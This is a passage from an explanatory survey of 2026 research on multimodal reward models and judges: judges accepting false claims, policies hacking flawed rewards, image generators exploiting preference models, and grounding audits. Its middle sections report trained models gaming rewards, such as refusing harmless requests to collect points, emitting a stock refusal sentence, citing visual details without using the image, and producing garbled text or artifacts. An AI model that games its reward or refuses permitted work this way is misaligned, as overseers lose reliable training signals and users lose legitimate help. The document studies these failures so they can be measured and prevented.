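The researchers added a short false claim about the image to each task. On average, the eight decision models then failed 18.8% of the tasks they had previously got right, and the five general models used for comparison failed 33.4% of theirs. The decision models adopted the false answer 43% of the time when looking for factory defects, but only 8% when sorting documents.

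For 456 of the tasks, the researchers then asked the models separately whether each false claim was true of the image. They also told the models that the added information was unverified and to base their answers on the images. The table gives average results for the decision models.

| Reply when asked about the false claim separately | Share of cases | Errors on the task | Errors with the instruction |
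|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected it | 86.5% | 21.5% | 14.7% |
| Accepted it | 13.5% | 55.0% | 52.4% |

As in the invented calculation for Qwen, errors were much more likely when the model had misread the image, but about 70% of them occurred where it had rejected the claim. Some of these errors were not caused by the claim, since the models sometimes failed the tasks without it. The better evidence is that the instruction removed nearly a third of the errors in the first row and almost none in the second. It helped models use what they had recognized in the image but could not supply details they had missed.

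The source of the text also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers added a wrong conclusion about the task itself. It made 13.4% of previously correct decisions wrong when attributed to an earlier system and 29.1% when attributed to a tool. Correct conclusions fixed 34.0% of mistakes when attributed to an earlier system and 59.2% when attributed to a tool. A model that simply trusted text less would lose some of that benefit, just as a stricter judge in JUPE would reject more correct answers.

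### Which remedies helped

JUPE tested five one-sentence additions to the prompt on ten judges that were shown persuasive explanations. Telling the judge to be conservative about accepting answers worked best, raising the rejection rate for wrong answers by a relative 25% over explanations alone. Telling it to determine its own answer first raised the rate by a relative 13%. If these judges started near the overall average of 30%, the instruction to be conservative would bring them to about 37%, still below their 42% rate without explanations.

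Warning the judge that the explanation might bias or persuade it was less effective. Results also varied a lot between models. The conservative prompt raised rejection by 22.7 points for Gemma 3-12B but lowered it by 1 point for InternVL3.5-8B, so a developer would have to test it on their own judge.

Prompts like these mostly change how strict the judge is. BIRCH goes further by having the judge correct the answers before comparing them, which makes it examine individual claims. *Grounding the Score* (Wang et al., March 2026) applies a related idea to process reward models. Its method checks the visual premise behind a step, such as the cylindrical hole that VisualPRM had accepted, and adjusts the step's score according to how reliable the premise appears to be.

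Wang and colleagues' model had the highest macro F1 of the process reward models they compared on VisualProcessBench, a collection of human-labeled steps. Many general judges also improved, without retraining, when the researchers added the same check. They take this as a sign that missing or unreliable grounding causes many of the errors in checking steps.

The improvement in general judges fits the finding that models often reject a false claim when asked about it separately. A premise check routinely tests the claim this way, before the surrounding reasoning can make it look reasonable. The check still depends on an accurate reading of the image, so a checker that mistakenly detected a hole would approve the false step.

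## What happens when models are optimised against these rewards (2026)

A judge's failure to penalise false claims matters more if a policy can learn to exploit it. Several groups optimised policies against imperfect rewards in 2026, but many used rule-based rewards, where a fixed program gives points to responses that match a reference answer or contain certain words. Those experiments show how policies respond to a flawed reward, but not whether they would find the weaknesses of a learned reward model.

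### Three kinds of hacking in a safety task

The rewards in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026) are mostly rule-based. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer harmless requests about images and refuse risky ones. They sort the failures into three categories, which can overlap:

- Decision hacking is choosing the action that the reward favours, such as refusing a harmless request.
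- Evidence hacking is mentioning visual details to collect points without basing the answer on the image.
- Reward-form hacking is falling back on a high-scoring template whatever the input.

The simplest reward, R1, uses the request's risk label and checks the response for refusal phrases. R2 gives fewer points for the decision and adds points for matching a reference answer. Neither uses the image. The points for the decision are:

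| Request | R1, refusal | R1, answer | R2, refusal | R2, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

R1 encourages refusal even when the training set has no ambiguous requests. If a policy can't tell whether a request is risky and puts the chance at $p$, refusing earns more on average when $6p > 3(1-p)$, which means when $p$ is above one third. In the training set without ambiguous requests, 234 of 649 were risky, or 36%, so refusing everything would earn slightly more than answering everything. Both rewards also subtract 0.01 points per word, which favours short refusals.

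R2 halves the decision points $b$ and adds a term for the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response:

$$r_{R2} = 0.5\,b + 3\sqrt{\text{share of reference words covered}} + \text{adjustments for length and repetition}$$

A stock refusal covers few words of a normal answer, so it now loses points on harmless requests in two ways.

### Measuring the damage

To grade the results, the researchers used Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger model, as an "oracle". It received the image, the request, the risk label and a reference response. They compared each trained policy with the same model before reinforcement learning, which they call the SFT model, using four measures:

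$$\text{RHR} = \Pr[\text{oracle labels } y_{RL} \text{ as hacking}]$$

$$\text{NRFR} = \Pr[\text{oracle labels } y_{RL} \text{ as hacking} \mid r(y_{RL}) > r(y_{SFT})]$$

$$\text{ROG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (s_{RL,i} - s_{SFT,i}), \qquad \text{WR} = \Pr[s_{RL} < s_{SFT}]$$

Here $y$ is a response, $r$ is the training reward and $s$ is the oracle's score from 0 to 10. The Reward Hacking Rate (RHR) is the share of all responses that the oracle labels as hacking. The Newly Rewarded Failure Rate (NRFR) is the same share among only the responses that earned more reward than the SFT model's. If the oracle labels 30 of 100 responses as hacking, and 20 of those are among the 40 whose reward rose, the RHR is 30% and the NRFR is 50%. The Reward-Oracle Gap (ROG) is the average change in quality, and the Worse Rate (WR) is the share of responses that got worse.

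In several settings, the NRFR was higher than the RHR. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning was creating failures, not just leaving old ones in place. The NRFR doesn't quite establish this, because it doesn't account for whether the SFT response was also a failure. If training shortened a needless refusal, the reward would rise and the response would count towards the NRFR, although the model had refused both times. The change in quality is better evidence of harm, since under R1 the 2B model's average quality score fell by 0.98 points while its reward rose.

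### Better rewards, larger models

The table gives the RHR in percent on 320 harmless or risky requests. R3 adds a check for visual evidence to R2.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| R2 | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| R3, keyword version | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Larger models hacked the reward less, but even at 32B, training with R1 made 54.9% of responses worse. R2 improved average quality at every size, although it made 26.4% of responses worse at 32B and 35% to 42% at the smaller sizes.

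Adding ambiguous requests raised the 2B model's RHR from 42.6% to 48.1% under R1 and from 25.5% to 30.6% under R2. The researchers attribute this to the reward's design rather than the difficulty of the requests. That explanation fits R1, which gives a higher reward for refusing an ambiguous request than for answering it. But R2 favours answering, and RHR rose almost as much, so difficulty or unclear grading probably contributed.

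The visual check in R3 compares the response with a prepared list of what the image shows, averaging about 19 entries. Matching 5 of 19 entries adds about 0.38 points, even if the response says nothing true about them. A second term penalises words found in neither the list nor the reference answer, but it can't detect a false statement made from listed words, such as "the laptop is on the cat".

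R3 had a higher RHR than R2 at every size, though each gap was only 7 to 11 responses. The researchers conclude that an unreliable visual check can be worse than no visual check.

Their comparison with a better check is less convincing. For chart questions, they replaced the word list with Qwen3-VL-235B, which judged whether the response's claims were grounded. This is the study's only learned reward, and adding it lowered the RHR from 10.0% to 8.5%. The paper says only the verifier changed between the two experiments, but the task changed too. The same model also served as both the training judge and the oracle, so the policy may partly have learned to produce responses that this model rates highly.

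### One phrase worth five points

To compare training algorithms, the researchers used an extreme reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else. The image and the request had no effect on the score.

GRPO, the algorithm used to train Perception-Judge, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other responses and doesn't divide. If one response in a group of eight earns 5 points and the rest earn −1, GRPO gives the highest-scoring response a weight of about 2.6 and RLOO gives it 6. RLOO therefore reinforces the refusal sentence much faster.

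GRPO's RHR was 48% to 53% across the 2B, 4B and 8B models, and RLOO's was 67% to 68%. The RHR of DAPO, a variant of GRPO with different limits on each update, fell from 67.2% at 2B to 45.5% at 8B. The researchers recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable. However, the test doesn't show whether an algorithm resists hacking or learns slowly, because the hack is exactly the behaviour being rewarded. Comparing the algorithms at equal reward, instead of after equal training, would help separate the two.

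### When a video model stops using the order of events

Policies can also learn to neglect the image when the reward only checks the final answer. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained an 8B Qwen3-VL model on video questions with a rule-based reward, 90% of it for a correct answer and 10% for the right format. At intervals during training, Xu shuffled the frames of separate test videos and recorded the share of answers that stayed the same, which Xu calls the visual-hacking score.

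The score was between 0.75 and 0.78 early in training, then rose to about 0.91 between steps 16 and 24. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve. Xu describes the early model as genuinely sensitive to the change, which seems generous because about three quarters of its answers stayed the same after the shuffle.

A model that gives the same answer after the frames are shuffled isn't necessarily taking a shortcut either. Shuffling leaves each frame intact, so a question about the colour of a car still has the same answer. A model that became better at reading single frames could therefore get a higher visual-hacking score without ignoring the video.

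Xu then added a grounding penalty of strength $\lambda$:

$$r = 0.9a + 0.1f - \lambda h$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer, $f$ is 1 for the right format, and $h$ is 1 if the answer is correct and stays the same after shuffling. A stronger penalty lowered the final visual-hacking score from 0.91 with no penalty to 0.67 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.48 at $\lambda=2$. At $\lambda=1$ the score first climbed to 0.89 and only later fell.

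The penalty's effect also depended on when it began. Xu applied it for 50 steps to checkpoints from different points in the unpenalised model's training. The score fell to 0.60 when the penalty began before the sharp rise, but stayed between 0.78 and 0.88 when it began afterwards.

Accuracy also fell, from 0.82 without the penalty to 0.61 and 0.55. Xu interprets the drop as the loss of accuracy gained through the shortcut, but the formula allows a less favourable explanation. At $\lambda=1$, a correct, well-formatted answer that remains correct after shuffling earns 0, while a wrong answer in the right format earns 0.1. The policy could therefore earn more by getting such questions wrong, including questions that don't depend on the order of events. The penalty also uses the same shuffling test as the visual-hacking score, so it partly trains the model to pass that test.

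### The same reward for a different skill

In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separated what a model uses at test time from what it learned in training. Their rule-based reward gave half its points for a correct answer and half for the format. In one experiment, they trained a 3B model on geometry problems and tested it with the real diagrams. Training with the diagrams raised accuracy by 0.238 from a base of 0.175. Training with a gray canvas in place of every diagram still raised it by 0.125.

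They then built a task that needs the image. Each image is a plot of labelled points, and a typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the point with the smallest y-coordinate. The question doesn't give the point's label, so the model has to find the point in the plot. They trained a 7B model on plots with 8 or 12 points and tested it on plots with 20.

After 30 steps, training with the images had raised accuracy by an average of 0.323 from a base of 0.425. Training with gray canvases produced almost no gain. A third version kept the images but added a caption from which the model could read the answer. Its training accuracy reached 0.97 to 0.99, so it earned about as much reward as before, but its accuracy with the image alone rose by only 0.120. Even with captions at test time, it scored at most 0.655.

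The answers were correct and deserved the reward, so this isn't reward hacking in the usual sense. The task didn't require the model to practise reading the plot. Preference pairs have the same problem when a reward model can judge them from the wording alone.

A model can also lose a skill while earning high reward. In two 400-step runs with real geometry diagrams, the 3B model's benchmark accuracy rose from 0.175 to 0.436 and 0.453. Its accuracy at locating named points, scored on pairs of plots where it had to answer both correctly, fell from 0.455 to 0.407 and 0.413. Ye and colleagues call this "grounding corrosion".

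Changing the training data helped without any change to the reward. When one third of the 7B model's training examples came from the new plots, accuracy on the 20-point test rose by 0.275, compared with 0.330 when all of them did. The model trained on the mixture also kept its accuracy on ordinary questions, while the model trained only on the new plots lost about 9 points on them.

### Why a better benchmark score may not select better answers

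Best-of-N selection is a milder form of optimisation than training, and it can test learned rewards directly. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues used it to test their small linear scoring layers (heads), most of which had learned to score a web caption above an altered copy. Policies with 2B and 8B parameters wrote 16 answers to each of 2,500 prompts, and a head then picked one answer per prompt. The prompts covered image captions, two existing question sets and 500 hard questions written by Claude.

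Two 2B heads trained on different parts of the same caption data scored similarly on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench that the researchers consider reliable for these heads (59.7% and 60.3%), but differed much more on VL-RewardBench. The first head scored lower on hallucination pairs (72.0% against 78.4%) and higher on reasoning pairs (63.4% against 56.8%).

The overall ranking also didn't predict how well the selectors chose answers. On the hard questions, the researchers compared each selector with a majority vote, which picks the policy's most common answer. The 8B policy's majority answer was wrong on 32% of the prompts, so a selector could improve on it.

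| Selector | VL-RewardBench accuracy | Gain over majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 8B head | 68.2% | 7.2 points |
| 2B head | 66.9% | 10.8 points |
| Untrained model scoring how probable each answer is | 54% to 57%, depending on size | 9.2 points |

The 8B head was better on the benchmark but worse at selection. The 2B head's lead over the untrained model was within the margin of error. On the two existing question sets, where the policy's common answers were more often right, majority vote beat the heads by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

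The researchers scored captions with CHAIR, which checks the objects a caption mentions against COCO's labels. Choosing with the heads trained on altered captions did about as well as taking the policy's most probable caption, although the 16 included better ones. The 8B head had scored 76.5% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, so it could often detect invented content in other models' answers.

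A head trained on the policy's own mistakes did better. The researchers used automatic checks to label the policy's answers as right or wrong and trained the head on 3,462 of the resulting pairs. It lowered the CHAIR hallucination rate by 5.1 points, and a version trained without one of the two caption prompt sets still lowered the rate on that set by 4.1 points. However, the head's accuracy on VL-RewardBench was only 61.5%, below both heads in the table. The researchers used CHAIR for both the training labels and the test, so the gain may not extend to invented colours or actions. A selector could also improve its CHAIR score by choosing captions that mention fewer objects.

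These results seem to conflict with Li, Wei and colleagues' finding that VL-RewardBench scores correlate above 0.9 with selection on MMMU-Pro. But the six judges in that study differed widely in ability, and a judge that can solve a question should do well on both tests. The new heads are much closer in ability, so what each one learned matters more. Benchmark pairs also compare answers from other models, while Best-of-N selection requires telling apart one policy's attempts, which may share the same mistakes.

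Selection results may not carry over to training, either. In one round of DPO, which trains a policy directly on preference pairs, pairs picked by a head lowered the hallucination rate from 44.6% to 39.0%. Labels from the automatic checks had improved selection, but training on pairs labelled this way lowered the rate only to 41.4%, about the same as randomly ordered pairs (41.2%).

### What image generators learn to exploit

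Learned rewards are common in image generation. Captioners trained on CLIP's score had learned to write garbled text, and image generators have learned to produce the visual equivalent. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a small generator, Janus-Pro-1B, on several rewards, one at a time, and tracked how other measures of quality changed.

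Optimising against HPS, a model trained to predict human preferences, produced striking but oversaturated pictures that followed the prompt less well. Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects, led to simple scenes centred on those objects. ORM, a vision-language model trained to judge whether a picture matches its prompt, had a similar effect. All three allowed structural errors such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Combining HPS with the detector reduced some of the biases but not these errors.

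The researchers then built a probe from 202 pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair are for the same prompt, but one is clean and the other has visible errors. A tie counts as half correct when accuracy is calculated.

| Reward | Clean picture scored higher | Tie | Flawed picture scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
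| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

The low accuracies have different causes. HPS nearly always scored the two pictures differently but was little better than chance. The detector usually gave both pictures the same score, and when the scores differed, it was right 46 times out of 59. It missed most of the errors, so making them usually did not lower a generator's reward.

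Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward as a remedy. It scores a picture by the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether the picture contains unrealistic artifacts. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS raised realism on WISE, a separate benchmark, from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Realism had also risen without ArtifactReward, from 0.36 before training to 0.45, so the other rewards had not made the pictures worse in every respect.

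### Preference training against visual skill

These blind spots may come partly from the preference data. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares HPSv3, a newer preference model, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model it started from. Preference training raised accuracy at predicting human choices from 56.6% to 66.8%, but average accuracy on eight visual tests, including SugarCrepe, fell from 89.4% to 76.5%. These tests show one image with a correct and an incorrect description, so the image's attractiveness can't decide the result.

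Ordinary preference pairs have one prompt and two images, which may differ in both beauty and correctness. Su and colleagues added pairs with one image $I$ and two prompts, $x_w$ and $x_l$. If a score consists of the image's average appeal $a(I)$ and a part $m(I,x)$ that depends on the prompt, the appeal cancels out:

$$r(I,x_w) - r(I,x_l) = [a(I)+m(I,x_w)] - [a(I)+m(I,x_l)] = m(I,x_w) - m(I,x_l)$$

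When both examples in a pair share an image, the reward model can lower its loss only through the part of its score that depends on the prompt. The shared image removes cues from appearance but not from wording, so oddly phrased wrong prompts could bring back the problem that SugarCrepe exposed.

The new pairs made up about 24% of the training mix. The resulting 2B model predicted human preferences about as well as HPSv3 (66.3%) and did much better on the visual tests. On GenEval, which checks objects, counts, colours and positions, using the model to select the best of 50 pictures gave scores of 64.5% with one generator and 78.1% with another, compared with 62.4% and 75.7% for the next-best reward. It also gave the best results in reinforcement learning with two other generators.

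### Blocking known hacks

A much larger preference dataset didn't prevent reward hacking. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a reward model on about 5 million human votes. When they optimised the generator FLUX.2-dev against it alone, the reward kept rising while image quality levelled off and then fell. Even the best checkpoint beat the original model only 50.7% of the time, according to a Gemini judge.

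Adding checks for requested content and unwanted additions raised the win rate to 64.2%. The researchers then examined 205 failures and found two recurring hacks. The generator added unrequested garbled text, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for another style. They built a detector for each hack using a vision-language judge. To detect the drift, the judge compared the picture with one from the original model.

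A detected hack cancels any positive preference score but earns nothing when absent:

$$\bar z = z - v\,\max(z, 0)$$

where $z$ is the normalised preference score and $v$ is 1 if a detector finds a hack that conflicts with the prompt. A picture with garbled text and a score of 1.2 drops to 0, while one with −0.5 stays at −0.5. This veto gave a win rate of 63.5%, against 52.6% when the researchers instead treated a clean result as an extra source of reward. An extra reward gives the policy another detector to exploit.

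However, the detectors didn't raise the overall win rate, which was 64.2% without them. Averaging the weights of the two trained models raised it to 66.0%, since the two tended to fail on different prompts. In blind votes by users on the Arena leaderboard, FLUX.2-dev's rating rose from 1,133 to 1,190 after training without the detectors, and the averaged model reached 1,202. The difference between 1,190 and 1,202 is within the margin of error.

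### From probe scores to optimised behaviour

Probes have been most informative when they tested for the errors that optimisation could produce. Su and colleagues tested counting, spatial relations and matching attributes to objects, and their reward model improved images' scores on GenEval, which tests the same skills. ArtifactReward did far better than the other rewards on the artifact probe, and it raised realism with every reward it was added to.

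Small differences between probe scores are much less useful. Of the three rewards that Hong and colleagues used separately in training, Grounding DINO had the highest accuracy on the artifact probe (0.58), but its generator had the lowest realism on WISE (0.41). HPS and ORM scored 0.53 and 0.56 on the probe, and their generators scored 0.45 and 0.48 on realism. The probe has 202 pairs, too few to reliably rank rewards whose scores are this close. The researchers also designed the probe after seeing the errors that training produced, so the results help explain a known hack more than they show that the probe can predict a new one.

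There is less evidence about rewards that score written answers. The heads in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* could recognise hallucinations in a benchmark and still be of little help with the policy's own captions. The larger training experiments used rules. None of these studies trained a policy against a judge whose response to swapped images or persuasive explanations had already been measured. A policy would plausibly learn to add explanations if its judge accepts them too easily, but these experiments don't test that.

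Li, Fan and colleagues recommend checking how well a reward model picks the best of the policy's own samples before relying on it. Anyone using the reward model for training would need to repeat that check as the policy changes.

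## When a low grounding score is a false alarm (October–November 2026)

A developer who tests a reward model before training with it can wrongly accept a model that ignores the image or wrongly reject one that uses it. Counterfactual edits should guard against the first mistake, but Khanbayov and Kurban argue that they can easily cause the second.

### The Verdict Grounding Score

The GroundJudge procedure starts with a written solution that agrees with the known answer to a question about an image. It then makes one visual claim in the solution false and keeps the rest of the text consistent, so that only the image should reveal the error. For the black laptop, the true text would say "black" and the false text "silver". A counterfactual edit would then recolour the laptop silver, making the false text true.

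The judge evaluates the false text with the original image and again with the edited one. If it reads both images correctly, it should reject the text the first time and accept it the second time. Some verdicts might change after any alteration to the file, so the researchers also re-encode the original image without changing its content. The Verdict Grounding Score (VGS) is

$$\text{VGS} = \Delta_{\text{flip}} - \Delta_{\text{null}}$$

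where $\Delta_{\text{flip}}$ is the share of verdicts that change after the truth-flipping edit and $\Delta_{\text{null}}$ is the share that change after the harmless re-encoding. If 45 of 100 verdicts change after the edit and 5 after the re-encoding, the VGS is 0.40.

A judge that never uses the image scores 0. A judge that is always right scores 1, but so does one that is always wrong, because its verdict also changes every time. The VGS therefore measures whether verdicts respond to the facts in the image, regardless of whether they are correct. Unlike the image reliance score, it requires no human preference labels.

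### Why a missed edit looks like an ignored image

Suppose a judge processes the image of the recoloured laptop but still reads the laptop's colour as black. Its verdict on the "silver" text stays the same, just as it would if the judge had ignored the image. Khanbayov and Kurban call this the perceptibility confound. If a verdict depends on the image only through the judge's reading of one attribute, the verdict can't change unless that reading changes. The VGS therefore can't exceed the share of items on which the edit changes the reading.

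Researchers disagree about why readings fail to change. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) suggests that models miss the edits. In its tests, five models answered questions such as whether a five-legged puma was an animal with four legs. They were right every time about the original images but only 25% of the time about the altered ones.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found that models clearly encode the relevant visual detail even when their answers follow the expectation set by the language. On this account, the expectation overrides the detail. The limit on the VGS applies whether a model fails to encode the detail or encodes it but doesn't use it, because "reading" here means the value that the verdict uses.

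### Detecting the error in the original image

The proposed remedy is a second measurement that needs no edited image. The judge sees the original image and scores both the true text $T$ and the false text $T_v$. The grounded-error detection rate (GEDR) is the share of items on which it scores the true one higher:

$$\text{GEDR} = \Pr\big[J(X,T) > J(X,T_v)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the judge's score and $X$ is the original image. This closely resembles Park and colleagues' test with altered answers. It also uses the kind of image a judge would be given in practice, whereas the VGS depends partly on how the judge processes images made for the test.

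If the two texts are equally plausible, a judge that ignores the image can't reliably favour the true one. When it ties on a share $p$ of the items, it picks the true text on $(1-p)/2$ of all items, which is never more than half. A GEDR above that level shows that the judge uses the image to some extent. An auditor who then takes a low VGS for the same judge and dataset to mean that the judge ignores the image has raised a false alarm. Khanbayov and Kurban call this check a false-alarm certificate. It doesn't show that the judge uses the image well enough to be a good reward model.

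### What the gap between the scores measures

The two scores can also be used to estimate how much accuracy the judge loses when reading edited images. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of original images on which it reads the relevant attribute correctly, and $\pi_2$ the corresponding share of edited images. With the laptop as the example, the derivation has four steps:

1. With the original image, the judge scores "black" above "silver" if it reads the laptop as black. If it misreads the colour as red, both texts look wrong and they tie. So $\text{GEDR} = \pi_1$.
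2. The "silver" text looks wrong with the original image and right with the edited one only if the judge reads the new colour correctly. So $\Delta_{\text{flip}} = \pi_2$.
3. Subtracting the harmless-change rate gives $\text{VGS} = \pi_2 - \Delta_{\text{null}}$.
4. Subtracting the VGS from the GEDR and rearranging gives

$$\pi_1 - \pi_2 = (\text{GEDR} - \text{VGS}) - \Delta_{\text{null}}$$

The left side is the edit-miss rate, the loss of reading accuracy caused by editing. Gemini 3.5 Flash has an average GEDR of 0.87 and an average VGS of 0.70, a gap of 0.17. Verdicts that changed after the harmless re-encoding account for 0.03 of the gap, and missed edits account for the other 0.14. By this estimate, the judge read about 87% of the original images correctly and 73% of the edited ones.

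### Nine judges on four datasets

The audit used 100 items from ChartQA, where the edit changes the value of a bar, and 104 from HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions that tend to provoke hallucinations. It also used 16 yes-or-no questions about bar charts from MathVista and 22 questions from ScienceQA that ask for the capital of a state highlighted on a US map. The table gives each judge's average over the four datasets.

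| Judge | VGS | GEDR | Gap | Missed edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
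| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

The GEDR was at least as high as the VGS in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset, the exception being Qwen2.5-VL on the 16 MathVista items. On ChartQA and HallusionBench, the average gap between the two scores was 0.32, and the typical judge registered only about 54% as many attributes after editing as before. Across all 36 combinations, the edits changed 41% of the verdicts, but re-encoding changed only 3.8%, so the verdicts were otherwise fairly stable.

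These averages give 16 MathVista items the same weight as 104 HallusionBench items, which inflates some judges' scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash had perfect scores on the 22 ScienceQA items. Its averages for the two larger datasets alone are 0.58 for VGS and 0.83 for GEDR, a gap of 0.25 instead of 0.17.

Eight of the nine judges were a generation behind the frontier. The exception, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had the highest VGS, which fits the idea that better vision makes edits easier to notice. But one newer model isn't enough to establish a trend, and the much older Qwen2.5-VL had a smaller average gap.

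Before they worked out the theory, Khanbayov and Kurban had noticed that the GEDR tended to be higher than the VGS, so the audit wasn't an independent test of the theory. They therefore wrote down the same prediction for a tenth judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, before running it. The prediction held on all four datasets. On ChartQA the VGS was 0.04 and the GEDR 0.21, and on HallusionBench the VGS was 0.31 and the GEDR 0.45. But both GEDRs are below one half, so neither meets the standard threshold for showing that this judge used the image.

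### Six apparent false alarms

The researchers then imagined an auditor who treats a VGS below 0.20 as proof that a judge ignores the image. The GEDR was above 0.5 in six cases, and they count all six as certified false alarms.

| Judge and dataset | Items | VGS | GEDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision, ScienceQA | 22 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HallusionBench | 104 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| InternVL3-8B, HallusionBench | 104 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
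| LLaVA-OneVision-7B, HallusionBench | 104 | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| InternVL3-8B, MathVista | 16 | 0.06 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, ChartQA | 100 | −0.05 | 0.51 |

Only the first two are convincing. A judge guessing at random would score at least 0.58 on 104 items about 7% of the time, and 0.51 on 100 items is close to chance. Without images, the five open-weight judges had detection rates as high as 0.60 on HallusionBench. Claude's 0.71 is clearly higher than that, but nobody measured Claude's rate without images.

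Llama on ScienceQA is the clearest case. It scored the true text higher on all 22 items, but none of its verdicts changed when the image was edited. Because the judge showed no instability on these items, the entire gap of 1.00 counts as missed edits under the formula.

The researchers' follow-up suggests another cause. Llama gave scores out of 10, and the VGS counted a change only when a score crossed the threshold between acceptance and rejection. After the edit, the average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5, but individual scores rarely crossed that threshold. The GEDR compares the scores directly, so it can detect smaller differences. The low grounding score is still a false alarm, but the coarse yes-or-no verdict caused at least part of it, so it is poor evidence for the perceptibility confound. The drop is also puzzling if these are scores for the false text, because the edit made that text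 true and should have raised its score.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that one visual attribute decides the verdict and that the judge treats the two texts alike apart from that attribute. The second assumption failed on MathVista. In a follow-up, three of the four judges scored correct texts about 7 to 9 out of 10 when the text concluded "yes", but only about 3 to 5 when it concluded "no". A judge with this bias may prefer one text for reasons unrelated to the picture.

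The two texts must also be equally plausible without the image. In the first version of the ScienceQA test, judges that couldn't see the image still detected nearly every error. The text named the highlighted state, so a judge could spot a wrong capital from general knowledge. Removing the name from the text and then from the question didn't help, because the false capital was almost never among the four answer choices. Fixing that reduced detection without the image to between 0.36 and 0.64, but it also cut the dataset from 48 items to 22.

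The third assumption is that when a judge misreads the original image, it doesn't read the injected false value. This is reasonable for a bar that could have many heights but impossible for an attribute with only two values, because every misreading gives the other value. Suppose a judge reads 80% of the original images and 80% of the edited ones correctly, and its mistakes on the two are independent. Its verdict changes when it reads both correctly (64%) or both incorrectly (4%), so the VGS is 0.68 if it is otherwise stable. The GEDR is 0.80, so the formula gives a loss of 0.12 although reading accuracy hasn't changed.

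HallusionBench and MathVista both have two-valued attributes, so the formula isn't guaranteed to hold for half of the 36 combinations. Of the two datasets with at least 100 items, only ChartQA satisfies the formula's assumption. The certificate doesn't depend on that assumption, so it is more reliable than the estimated share of missed edits.

If missed edits explain the low scores, larger edits should be easier to notice and should raise the VGS. The researchers tested this with four judges on 511 ChartQA edits of different sizes. For three judges, the scores didn't rise with the size of the edit, and for the fourth they hardly varied. The test therefore didn't support the proposed explanation, though it doesn't disprove the formula.

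The VGS can also be too high if a judge responds to traces of the editing. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) addresses unintended changes by marking the region that should change, then requiring enough change inside it and very little outside. Khanbayov and Kurban instead applied their editing tool to an irrelevant part of each image and used the result as the harmless change. This shifted the eight older judges' VGS by only 0.025 on average, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's ChartQA score from 0.38 to 0.27.

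People checked 50 edits from each of the two larger datasets and found all of them valid. The researchers left out a fifth dataset, GQA, which contains everyday photographs, because reviewers accepted only 70% of its edits after seven rounds of fixes, below the required 95%. In 16 of the 30 failures, the colour change wasn't visible.

### Neither score predicts which answer a judge selects

In a separate Best-of-N experiment, eight judges picked from sets of candidates that each had one correct text and several with errors. On ChartQA, the rate at which they picked a visually false candidate ranged from 11% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 71% (Llama 3.2 Vision).

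Neither the VGS nor the GEDR reliably predicted these rates. VisualPRM had the second-highest VGS in the audit but made a visually false choice 42% of the time. Claude made the fewest such choices, despite detecting only 21% of the ChartQA errors in the paired test. Judges with a higher GEDR tended to make more visually false choices on ChartQA and fewer on ScienceQA, although eight judges are too few to establish either relationship. Khanbayov and Kurban recommend always reporting the GEDR beside the VGS. That is sensible for deciding whether a judge uses the image at all, but it doesn't replace testing which answers the judge selects.

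### A simulator that supplies the facts

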